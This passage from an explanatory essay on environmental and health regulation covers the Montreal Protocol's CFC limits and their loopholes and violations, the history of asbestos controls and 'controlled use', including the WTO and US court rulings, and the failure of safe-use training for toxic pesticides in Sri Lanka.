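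The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) instead required member states to stop their industries from adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, and to cut the use of both gases in aerosols by at least 30 percent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. According to UNEP (1985), the UN's environment programme, its governing council recommended both lower use and a halt to new capacity in spring 1980.

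When governments began to negotiate a treaty, the Americans and the Europeans each proposed roughly what they had already done at home. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on a book by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, describes both proposals. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland (the Toronto Group) proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays. The European Community followed its industry's position and wanted a cap on production capacity.

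By 1985 the Toronto Group was offering each country a choice of four measures: cut CFC use in aerosols by 80 percent, ban non-essential aerosols, cut aerosol use by 70 percent and cap production capacity, or cut total CFC use by 20 percent. The European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) argued against this plan using sales figures from the main Western and Japanese producers. Between 1976 and 1983, sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols fell from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes, while sales for all other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000. Growth in other uses had therefore offset just over half of the fall in aerosol sales. The Commission calculated that if those other uses grew by only 3 percent a year, total production would reach three times its 1983 level before 2030, whatever happened to aerosols.

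The Commission also argued that a cap on factories would be easier to monitor, because CFCs had few producers and many thousands of users. But by the Commission's own figures, European factories were running at about 65 percent of capacity, so they could raise their output by roughly half before the cap had any effect. On its projection, they would reach the cap around 2000.

Each plan suited the industry of the side that proposed it. American companies had already lost most of their aerosol market, so a worldwide aerosol ban would cost them little. European companies had idle factories that a cap on capacity would let them use. Each side was also right about the flaw in the other's plan, since the aerosol ban left most uses of CFCs free to grow and the cap did not require anyone to cut production. The Council of the European Communities described its own earlier controls as "of limited effect"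 in the preamble to its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991).

### How the Montreal Protocol counts CFCs

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It adopted the European idea of controlling supply, but it limited actual production rather than production capacity, and it required cuts. Each member had to cap its production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, at 80 percent of those levels from July 1993, and at 50 percent from July 1998. A separate limit froze halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The treaty set no limits on particular uses, so a government could reserve its CFCs for hospitals or allow all of them to be used in hairspray.

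Some CFCs destroy more ozone than others, so the treaty weights each one by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage that a kilogram does relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* gives the calculation:

Production = the sum of (tonnes of each CFC made × its weight)

Consumption = production + imports − exports, all weighted in the same way

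Suppose, with invented figures, that a country had this trade in 1986:

| | Tonnes | Weight | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 produced | 60,000 | 1.0 | 60,000 |
| CFC-113 produced | 50,000 | 0.8 | 40,000 |
| CFC-11 imported | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| CFC-12 exported | 5,000 | 1.0 | 5,000 |

Its production is 60,000 + 40,000 = 100,000 weighted tonnes, and its consumption is 100,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 105,000. Under the freeze it may consume 105,000 tonnes but produce only 100,000, so it has to import the other 5,000. From 1998 it may produce 50,000 and consume 52,500, in whatever mix of CFCs it chooses. If it makes only CFC-113, for instance, it can produce 62,500 actual tonnes, since 62,500 × 0.8 = 50,000. The treaty also allowed some extra production to supply developing countries, which this example leaves out.

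"Consumption" in this formula measures supply. A government can calculate it from factory and customs records without knowing who bought the CFCs or what they did with them.

EPA built the American system around the few companies that made or imported CFCs. It proposed to give tradable quotas to those that had done so in 1986, probably no more than 15 to 20 companies. Users would need no permit. As supply shrank, the price would rise, and the firms that could replace CFCs most cheaply would stop buying them first. EPA's usual method would have been to decide which industries had to cut back and by how much. It argued in the Federal Register notice that this would be burdensome because many thousands of small firms used CFCs, and that growth in unregulated uses could cancel out the reductions.

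EPA worried that this system would give producers a windfall, because scarcity would let them charge more for the CFCs they were still allowed to make. Higher prices also gave some buyers little reason to use less. CFCs were such a small part of the cost of a computer that its manufacturer might just pay more, leaving less for everyone else. Congress partly addressed these problems by taxing CFCs from January 1990 and raising the tax every year.

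A limit on production also works only if factories cannot move to a country outside the treaty. EPA's model projected that the ozone layer would shrink by 39.9 percent by 2075 without controls, and by 20.4 percent if the United States alone halved its use of CFCs. If most countries halved theirs and froze halons, the projected loss was 1.3 percent. The treaty therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect. To attract developing countries, it let those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts by ten years.

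### From a cut to a phase-out

In June 1990, in London, the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. In November 1992, in Copenhagen, they brought the deadline forward to 1996, with exemptions for essential uses and a later deadline for developing countries. The original treaty had made such changes fairly easy. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed if it accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. Unlike in the landmine talks in Geneva, a few reluctant states could not block the change.

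New scientific findings best explain when the rules were tightened. A 1989 assessment found that winter ozone over the northern hemisphere had declined by 3 to 5 percent between 1969 and 1986, and further studies tied the ozone "hole" over Antarctica to chlorine. The London agreement followed within about a year. In December 1991 another assessment reported losses in spring and summer too. NASA published alarming measurements from the Arctic on 3 February 1992, and eight days later President Bush announced that the United States would phase out CFCs early. The Copenhagen agreement followed that November.

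Science is a weaker explanation for the first cut. British researchers had reported the Antarctic hole in 1985, but nobody had established its cause when governments signed the treaty, and the latest international assessment had found no significant change in total ozone worldwide, so the negotiators relied on projections. According to UNEP's record of one session, its director, Mostafa Tolba, had feared that disagreement among scientists would become an excuse for doing nothing, and was relieved when the leading modellers reached a consensus in Würzburg.

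Substitutes made the phase-out affordable, though some of the most important ones became available only after governments had set the deadline. HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and later replaced CFC-12 in many refrigerators and cars, had only recently gone on sale in limited quantities by January 1993. The limits and the tax gave companies a reason to develop it. Once companies had alternatives, they cut production faster than the treaty required. EPA reported in 1993 that US production of CFCs and similar chemicals was more than 40 percent below the treaty's limits.

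The producers' interests changed over time. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed restrictions for years before backing an international limit in 1986. In early March 1988 it told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over populated areas, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. It was well placed to sell the replacements, and a worldwide phase-out would prevent competitors from undercutting them with cheap CFCs. This probably explains why DuPont supported a phase-out once one seemed likely, but it does not show that the company wanted a ban from the start.

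A ban on CFCs was practical to enforce because there were few producers. This cannot explain the timing of the ban, since there were already few producers in 1980, when EPA considered a freeze and abandoned it.

Controls on production also made controls on use much less important. In 1990 Congress told EPA to ban non-essential products that released CFCs, including the party streamers and noise horns that the 1978 rule had missed. When EPA issued the ban in 1993, it wrote that the earlier phase-out date had dramatically reduced the need for aggressive action on individual products, and it exempted red pepper spray for repelling bears. EPA banned the remaining CFC aerosols and packaging foams mainly to stop manufacturers from returning to CFCs when a ban on some of the less harmful substitutes began in 1994.

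### Inhalers and feedstock

People with asthma inhale many of their medicines from small pressurised canisters, and for decades the propellant was a CFC. These inhalers stayed legal after 1996 as an essential use, but FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential Use Determinations* (1999) explains that the United States had to ask the other members every year for a specific amount of CFCs. FDA decided which medicines qualified. Under the standard it finalised in *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential-Use Determinations* (2002), a medicine would lose its exemption once alternatives served patients adequately, so FDA could end the exemption one drug at a time. CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common asthma drug in the United States, had to leave the market at the end of 2008.

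A larger exemption covers feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory converts into other chemicals. The treaty's current definition of production, in *Montreal Protocol Substances Ozone*, excludes any amount "entirely used as feedstock". The reasoning was that using a feedstock destroys it, so almost none would escape. Governments assumed about 0.5 percent would leak, and many people expected this use to die out.

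Neither expectation was correct. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical feedstock emissions at 3.6 percent of production, compared with the assumed 0.5 percent. Feedstock use also grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected*, partly because factories need these chemicals to make the gases that replaced CFCs. Reimann and colleagues calculate that if the leak rate stays this high, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would (range 6 to 11 years).

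This is another case of insufficiency, on a smaller scale and within a ban. A factory that leaks 3.6 percent of its feedstock does not exceed any production limit, because feedstock does not count towards one. Unlike the inhaler exemption, the feedstock exemption had no annual quota and no test for ending it. Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study, describes feedstock as almost the only remaining reason to produce ozone-depleting chemicals, in Winn (2026), *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*. The campaign group EIA International wants governments to close the exemption, and quotes Reimann as calling on them to tighten controls on emissions from these industrial processes. Cutting leaks would address the problem without requiring factories to stop making the replacements.

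### Smuggling and the return of CFC-11

People have also broken the ban. Millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed CFC-12 after factories in rich countries had stopped making it, and developing countries could legally produce it for longer. E Magazine's *Ozone Layer Recovery* (2004) describes a Florida man who pleaded guilty after trying to bring in ninety 30-pound cylinders in hidden compartments on his boat. Recycled CFCs remained legal and did not count as production. This helped smugglers because a cylinder of new CFC-12 looks the same as one of recycled gas.

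The most serious known violation involved CFC-11. Old foam and equipment were still leaking the gas, but countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall steadily. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had started arriving with other industrial pollutants. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and thought someone was probably making the gas again in secret.

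In 2019 a group that included Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol looked for the source by comparing readings from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with models of the winds. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The source of the rest is uncertain, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring stations close enough to detect it. Undercover investigators had meanwhile found Chinese manufacturers of insulating foam using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

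The small number of producers had made the phase-out easy to police, but this gas seems to have come from small plants hidden from regulators. Government reports would not have revealed them, but the air samples did because they did not depend on honest reporting by anyone under the treaty. The whaling commission, by contrast, had relied on catch figures from the whalers' own governments. Even so, the rise was not published until about six years after it began. Chinese authorities then inspected foam makers and shut down illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China and the global total had both fallen to about their earlier levels.

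## Asbestos and the doctrine of controlled use

Asbestos is the name for several minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. The fibres resist fire and most solvents, and a mill can spin and weave them like cotton. Miners began digging chrysotile, or white asbestos, at Thetford in Quebec in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from asbestos. Manufacturers later also used blue asbestos (crocidolite) and brown asbestos (amosite), which belong to another mineral group, the amphiboles. Asbestos insulated boilers and ships, lined brakes, and strengthened the cement in roofing sheets and water pipes. It also prevented fires. In *Asbestos*, a history for the European Environment Agency, Gee and Greenberg cite a claim from 1919 that asbestos could have saved 95 percent of the 2,216 people who died in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

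Controlled use is the doctrine that a hazardous product is acceptable if working practices limit people's exposure to it. Asbestos producers were the first to argue for it at length. Asbestos mainly harms people who breathe its dust, whereas CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape. An asbestos-cement sheet on a roof releases little dust until someone cuts, drills or breaks it, so rules on how people handle asbestos could in principle make it safe.

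### Diseases that take decades to appear

Some asbestos fibres are thin enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung, too long for immune cells to engulf and too durable for the body to dissolve. The inflammation they cause can last for years. It scars the lungs (asbestosis) and can lead to lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is normally fatal within a year.

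Asbestosis and lung cancer usually follow ten or more years of exposure, but a few months can be enough to cause mesothelioma. Lung cancer tends to appear 20 to 25 years after the first exposure and mesothelioma after about 40. Smoking made the link between asbestos and lung cancer harder to prove. In one set of studies, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50.

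This delay can hide a rule's failure from the people who enforce it. Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1950. An inspector can confirm this within a day, but lung cancers among workers hired that year will not appear until about 1970, and mesotheliomas will not appear until about 1990. By then the factory will probably have cut its dust again, and its managers can say that the deaths reflect conditions that no longer exist. Nobody can refute them for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

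People argued from the start that controlling dust would make asbestos safer to work with. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in an asbestos factory for fourteen years. The patient said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the carding room when he joined. Murray added that factories were now said to be taking more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry did not check the nine deaths and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

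In 1938 the US Public Health Service suggested the first American limit on asbestos dust, a maximum of 5 million particles per cubic foot of air, based on a study of asbestos workers. Lemen and Landrigan (2017), in *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, point out that most of those workers had been in the job for less than five years, and only 66 for more than ten. Even so, three had developed asbestosis at dust levels below the proposed limit. The Public Health Service called the figure tentative, but it remained the American standard for 30 years.

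### The British rules of 1931

Britain introduced the world's first regulations on asbestos dust in 1931, after a factory doctor, E. R. A. Merewether, and an engineer, C. W. Price, studied 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of the workers had asbestosis, including 66 percent of those who had worked for 20 years or more. This was probably an underestimate, because the study left out people who had quit because of illness.

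The regulations required dust control in parts of the manufacturing process, and the government set up medical checks and compensation alongside them. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, and other evidence suggests that this was not because factories complied. In the 1970s the parliamentary ombudsman strongly criticised the inspectors' record at Acre Mill, an asbestos factory in Yorkshire.

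The rules were also too narrow. They did not cover people who used asbestos after it left the factory, and they were designed to prevent asbestosis, before researchers had established the cancer risk. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that workers with at least 20 years' exposure at a Rochdale factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. Directors of Turner Brothers, the company that ran the factory, had tried to suppress the finding. Doll could not tell how well the 1931 rules worked, because few of the workers had spent 20 years working only under the improved conditions.

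Governments then lowered the limits repeatedly. The American figures below for 1971 and 1991 come from *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court's judgment on the first American ban.

| Year | Limit | Fibres per millilitre of air |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | American industrial hygienists' recommendation | 12 |
| 1969 | British regulations | 2 |
| 1971 | First US federal workplace limit | 12 |
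| 1979 | British inquiry's recommendation | 1 for white asbestos, 0.5 for brown |
| 1984 | British regulations | 0.5 for white, 0.2 for brown |
| 1991 | US workplace limit then in force | 0.2 |

By 1991 the United States had cut its workplace limit for asbestos to one-sixtieth of the 1971 level. Each cut probably saved lives, but it also meant that workers exposed at the previous limit had run a risk that the government no longer accepted. Britain's 1969 limit was insufficient because, as the epidemiologist Julian Peto estimated, one worker in ten would develop asbestosis even in a factory that complied with it exactly.

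### The people who met asbestos later

There were few enough asbestos factories for inspectors to visit them all. After asbestos left the factories, insulation workers, builders, plumbers, electricians and mechanics handled it at hundreds of thousands of sites. Some of them knew what it was, but a plumber drilling through an old wall often did not, and a warning label on the original package didn't help someone who found the material thirty years later.

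In the early 1960s, Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, measured how asbestos had affected the health of insulation workers. A company had refused to show him its records, so he used a trade union's instead. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Among 632 insulators, 45 had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 6.6, and four had died of mesothelioma, which is normally very rare.

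The best figures for the building trades came much later. In a 2009 paper, Christine Rake, Julian Peto and colleagues compared 622 British mesothelioma patients with 1,420 other people. They estimated the lifetime risk of mesothelioma for men born in the 1940s who had spent more than ten years in a trade before age 30.

| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| British factory workers with at least 20 years' service, 1930 | 66 percent had asbestosis |
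| American insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 1960s | 86 percent had asbestosis |
| British carpenters born in the 1940s | 1 in 17 develop mesothelioma |
| British plumbers, electricians and painters born in the 1940s | 1 in 50 develop mesothelioma |
| Other British construction workers born in the 1940s | 1 in 125 develop mesothelioma |

The studies show that asbestos was very dangerous to people outside the factories, but they cannot show exactly how much worse off the downstream users were, because they measured different diseases in different decades. They are weaker evidence about modern rules, since the carpenters had breathed most of their dust before the limits of the 1980s.

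People who never worked with asbestos also became ill. Muriel Newhouse studied 76 mesothelioma cases in London in the 1960s. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of one factory. A surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 had spent four years as a student and trainee at the Middlesex Hospital in London, where damaged pipe insulation was shedding blue asbestos in the tunnels.

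Researchers were slow to look beyond the factories, which Peto later called a "stupid mistake". At a 1964 conference in New York, one paper suggested that the Rochdale factory might have eliminated its fatal hazards. Selikoff presented his results on insulation workers at the same meeting.

### Controlled use becomes a doctrine

As the evidence grew, governments began to ban the most dangerous types and uses. Denmark banned asbestos for insulation and waterproofing in 1972, and Britain banned blue and brown asbestos from 1986, according to Kazan-Allen's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for bans. Producers increasingly defended only chrysotile, or white asbestos. In 1984 the Canadian and Quebec governments helped the industry set up the Asbestos Institute in Montreal to promote its safe use around the world.

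They argued that chrysotile was less dangerous than the amphiboles, that modern products locked the fibres into cement or resin, and that good working practices could control the remaining dust. Some evidence supported the first claim. John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton, two British government statisticians, estimated in 2000 that for equal exposure the risks of mesothelioma from white, brown and blue asbestos were roughly in the ratio 1 to 100 to 500. The gap was smaller for lung cancer. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded by 1986 that all three types cause cancer and that no level of exposure is known to be safe.

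The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, adopted its Asbestos Convention, No. 162, in the same year. The convention forbids blue asbestos and most spraying of asbestos. For other uses, governments must set exposure limits, employers must control and measure dust, and suppliers must label their products. Only qualified contractors may remove crumbling insulation. Producers cited the convention as international approval of controlled use. But it also requires governments to replace or prohibit asbestos where this is necessary to protect workers and technically practicable. In 2006 the ILO's annual conference resolved that nobody should use the convention to justify continued use of asbestos.

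### Canada's case at the World Trade Organization

France had practised controlled use for years before it banned all asbestos from January 1997. The decree allowed temporary exemptions for chrysotile where no safer substitute would work, and ministers had to review the exemptions every year. Canada, a major exporter of chrysotile, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

WTO rules let governments restrict trade when "necessary" to protect human life or health. A ban is not necessary if the government could reasonably be expected to use a less restrictive measure that achieves the same aim. The dispute therefore became a formal hearing on whether controlled use worked. *European Communities* (2001), the WTO Appellate Body's final ruling, sets out the arguments.

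Canada said the danger came from crumbly materials containing amphiboles, not from dense products such as chrysotile cement. It argued that controlled use would protect people with less damage to trade, and that international standards already described how to do it. In Canada's view, France could reject controlled use only by showing that it was impossible to implement, and should have examined it product by product. Canada also warned that the French would now breathe substitute fibres whose risks were poorly understood.

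The panel of first instance consulted four scientists, who all agreed that chrysotile fibres and chrysotile-cement products endanger health. The panel found no evidence of a safe threshold for the two cancers. It concluded that nobody had yet shown that controlled use was effective in general. Even where users applied the practices more reliably, exposure could be high enough to leave a "significant residual risk". The panel was most doubtful that controlled use would work among builders and do-it-yourself enthusiasts, the main users of chrysotile cement.

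Canada complained that the scientists had no expertise in controlled use. The Appellate Body replied that Canada had taken part in choosing them and had not objected at the time. Some of the scientists had declined to answer questions outside their fields. Canada's complaint does point to a weakness in the evidence, which was much stronger on the dangers of chrysotile than on how builders handled it. But this weakness also hurt Canada's case, because there was little proof that controlled use had protected builders.

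The Appellate Body ruled for France in March 2001. It rejected Canada's argument that a ban was justified only if controlled use was impossible, and asked instead whether controlled use would achieve France's aim. WTO members may choose their own level of health protection, and France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease. Controlled use would leave a significant risk, so it was not a reasonably available alternative. The substitutes did not have to be harmless, only less dangerous than chrysotile.

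The ruling confirmed that a government aiming to stop all new disease may ban asbestos. It did not decide whether controlled use would be enough for a country willing to accept some deaths. The Appellate Body also overturned the panel's finding that asbestos and its substitutes were "like" products, so Canada had not proved discrimination. One academic commentary, *EC – Asbestos*, criticises the decision's reasoning but considers the result uncontroversial.

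### The American judgment of 1991

Ten years earlier, an American court had compared a ban with controlled use under a statute that did not let the regulator aim for zero risk. EPA had begun work on asbestos in 1979 and issued its rule, *Asbestos* (1989), a decade later, with a record of more than 45,000 pages. The rule would have ended the manufacture, import and sale of almost all asbestos products in three stages by 1997. EPA chose a ban mainly because the products release fibres during use and maintenance as well as in factories. Other agencies could protect workers, miners or consumers separately, but none could regulate asbestos throughout its life cycle.

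Industry groups sued, and Canada and Quebec filed briefs supporting them. The Fifth Circuit agreed that EPA could regulate asbestos throughout its life cycle and could ban products that had not yet been invented, but it struck down most of the rule.

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the law EPA had used, required the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. It listed EPA's options roughly in order of severity, with outright bans first. The court held that EPA had to consider its options from the mildest up, estimate the costs and benefits of each, and choose a ban only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to a reasonable level. EPA had calculated the effects of a ban and of no further action, but not of anything in between. It had also refused to compare the ban with using the best dust controls already available for workplaces, which made the ban look more beneficial.

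EPA had considered controlled use and rejected it because no exposure was free of risk, but this reason was not enough under the statute. EPA also argued in court that its exposure estimates were reasonable overall because contractors seldom obeyed the workplace rules. This noncompliance could have been a strong argument against controlled use, but the agency used it to justify not correcting a different figure that was too high, and the court rejected that justification.

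The judges also objected to the price of some of the bans.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Whole rule | 148–202 | $450–800 million | $2–5 million |

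The final figure comes from dividing the totals, so it does not show the large differences between products. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit, and the court was "tempted to uphold" that part of the ban. But it objected that EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free brakes would cause more road deaths, even though an engineering study commissioned by the agency had raised doubts about their safety. EPA had also not assessed the cancer risk from making plastic pipe, the most likely substitute for asbestos cement pipe.

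Delayed harm made the ban harder to justify. EPA counted only thirteen years of benefits, though mesothelioma usually takes much longer to appear. The court criticised this as arbitrary and would not let the agency justify almost any cost by pointing to lives saved later, which it had not counted. The court also wanted EPA to discount future deaths from the date of injury instead of the date of exposure. At 3 percent a year, a death 40 years after exposure would then count as 1 ÷ 1.03^40, or about 0.31 of a death today.

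Regulators could justify banning almost any product on safety grounds alone, so there is an obvious case for requiring them to try lesser restrictions first. But they then have to estimate how well people will follow rules that do not exist yet, and for asbestos the results would take decades to appear. Rothschild (2024) writes that many people came to regard the Toxic Substances Control Act as a dead letter after the judgment, and EPA stopped using it to prohibit chemicals.

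### The American ban of 2024

The judgment left a few of the 1989 prohibitions in place. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* list flooring felt, several paper products and any use of asbestos that began after 1989.

American consumption fell sharply anyway, from more than 700,000 tons a year in the 1960s and 1970s to 14,600 tons in 2000. Lemen and Landrigan attribute this to workplace regulation, bans on particular uses and lawsuits by sick workers. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it, although it was still profitable. A country can therefore end most new use without a general ban, but the lawsuits came decades too late to protect the people who brought them.

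Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024, EPA issued a new rule that bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, including brake parts, gaskets, and the filters that some chlorine factories use, with deadlines from months to years. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, reports that EPA began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July. The rule does not require anyone to remove the asbestos already in buildings.

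Chemical companies' associations challenged the ban as too strict, while a union, firefighters and public health groups, with Lemen and Landrigan among them, challenged it as too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban, dismissed all the challenges. It ruled that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. One firefighters' union had cited data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the normal rate, but the judges considered its claim of increased risk too speculative.

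The ban is therefore in force, but the court has not ruled on whether EPA justified it. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. That rule banned 40 of 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The asbestos panel called the two rules similar and declined to discuss what the earlier decision might mean for future cases.

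### Countries that still use asbestos

Russia, Kazakhstan and China mine most of the world's asbestos, and India is one of the largest buyers. Russia banned the amphiboles in 1999 and China in 2002, but both still allow chrysotile. Supporters of continued use make much the same case as Canada did. They add that asbestos cement provides cheap, durable roofs and water pipes for people who cannot afford alternatives, and that mining towns depend on the work. Since 2006, a few governments have repeatedly blocked proposals to list chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention. Listing would only require exporters to obtain the importing country's informed consent.

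The argument about cost is serious in poor countries, but controlled use is also hardest to carry out there. A builder who cuts roofing sheets with a power saw needs water or an extractor, a good mask and some knowledge of the danger, but labour inspectors rarely visit small building sites. Any disease caused by exposure there now may not appear until the 2060s.

Bans have not always lasted either. Croatia banned asbestos in 2006 but six weeks later again allowed factories to make asbestos products for export. Mongolia lifted part of its ban in 2011 so that power stations and some other industries could use the material. Sri Lanka planned to ban asbestos roofing from 2018, but shelved the plan in December 2017 after Russia suspended imports of Sri Lankan tea, saying it had found a beetle in a shipment. But Canada announced a ban in 2016, fifteen years after it lost the case against France.

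Brazil, which also mined chrysotile, wrote controlled use into federal law in 1995. Law 9,055 banned the amphiboles but allowed companies to mine, process and sell chrysotile if they met conditions on dust and workers' health. But by 2001 the four most industrialised states, which made up 70 percent of the national market, had passed bans. The industry challenged state bans in the Supreme Court.

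In August 2017 five of the nine justices taking part voted to strike down the federal permission, one fewer than the constitution required. The court upheld São Paulo's ban the same day, and in November it applied its reasoning nationwide, which ended the legal use of chrysotile. The justices relied mainly on the scientific consensus about chrysotile and the availability of substitutes, without needing to find that companies had broken the conditions of the 1995 law. They also cited ILO Convention 162 because it requires governments to replace asbestos where they can, although producers had used the same treaty to defend controlled use. In 2019 the state of Goiás, where Brazil's last asbestos mine is, passed a law allowing the mine to keep producing chrysotile for export.

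## Highly toxic pesticides in Sri Lanka

Synthetic pesticides spread across Sri Lanka's farms from the 1960s. Many of the insecticides were organophosphates, which harm the nervous systems of people as well as insects. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades pesticides by short-term toxicity, with the most toxic in class I. By 2002 industrialised countries had banned or strictly controlled most class I products, but shops in developing countries still sold them freely, according to *Pesticide poisoning in the developing world* (Eddleston, Karalliedde and colleagues, 2002).

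*Survey of Pesticide Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Copplestone, Jeyaratnam and Seneviratne, 1982) sampled hospital records and estimated that pesticides put about 13,000 people a year in hospital and killed 1,000 of them. Attempted suicide accounted for 73 percent of the cases, and accidents and exposure at work for most of the rest. The national suicide rate rose from 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, when it was among the highest in the world. Pesticides caused about four in five of those deaths.

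### The conditions for safe use

As with asbestos, the first response was to change how people handled pesticides. The Control of Pesticides Act of 1980 allowed the government to regulate imports, labels, packaging, sale, storage and use. In 1985 the FAO issued a voluntary international code asking manufacturers to label and package their products suitably for each market.

Much of the practical work was teaching users to be careful. *Pesticides* (Smit 2002), the proceedings of a workshop in Colombo, includes the pesticide industry's account of its programme. The trade association aimed to train 20,000 farmers, 1,000 schoolchildren and 150 dealers a year. It also handed out free safety equipment and ran televised quizzes. Controls on sale were much weaker. Grocery shops sold pesticides and asked buyers few questions, and companies advertised them on prime-time television.

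Some countries licensed the people who could buy certain pesticides. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of pesticide restrictions in 15 countries. Licensing generally dated from 1960 to 1975 and complete bans from 1984 to 2012. Sri Lanka's conditions on pesticide use were looser than licensing, since some were law and others only advice. They also depended on a very large number of users, because almost half of the country's households worked in agriculture.

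### Precautions that farmers could not take

Van der Hoek, Konradsen and colleagues (1998), in *Pesticide poisoning*, studied an irrigation district where serious poisoning was very common. They concluded that farmers already knew a good deal about the dangers but sprayed unsafely because the recommended protection was impossible to use in local conditions. Sales promotions and easy credit also encouraged farmers to spray too often and at too high a concentration.

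Eddleston and colleagues describe why the instructions were hard to follow. Protective clothing was expensive and impractical in a hot, humid climate. Labels were often in a language the farmer did not know, and many farmers could not read. Farmers told to wash off splashes at once could not do so in a field without water. One bottle photographed in 2001 carried the warning "Poison. Do not re-use" in three languages but no information about its contents.

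The FAO's code already addressed this problem with a clause against selling products that need "uncomfortable and expensive protective clothing", especially to small farmers in the tropics. Eddleston and colleagues point out that this clause would have kept class I pesticides out of tropical countries if companies had followed it. But the code was voluntary, and governments without enough staff to regulate pesticides could not police it either.

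Smit tested 216 farmers in another irrigation district, Uda Walawe, and 55 fishermen for comparison. Nearly a quarter of the farmers had suffered acute poisoning at work. More than half had attended demonstrations of integrated pest management, which aims to reduce spraying by teaching farmers to watch their crops and protect the insects that eat pests. These farmers had also received safe-use training more often than the others. They were more likely to wear hats and long sleeves, but hardly any farmers in either group wore gloves, masks or boots.

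Smit also measured a blood enzyme that organophosphates suppress. In the spraying season, its activity fell by 11 percent in ordinary farmers, 8 percent in those who had attended the demonstrations and 3 percent in the fishermen. The trained farmers had sprayed insecticide for 11 hours per hectare in one season, compared with 59 for the others. Spraying less probably protected them more than their clothing did. They may also have already been more careful before the training.

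### Deaths that instructions could not prevent

Better protective clothing would have prevented illness but few deaths. Over one year, researchers recorded 242 pesticide poisonings at two hospitals in the Uda Walawe area, and 83 percent were intentional. Of the 238 patients whose outcome they knew, 44 died, all by suicide. Safety instructions are written for people who want to avoid poisoning, so Van der Hoek and colleagues expected training in safe use to be ineffective in Sri Lanka and recommended restricting the most hazardous products instead.

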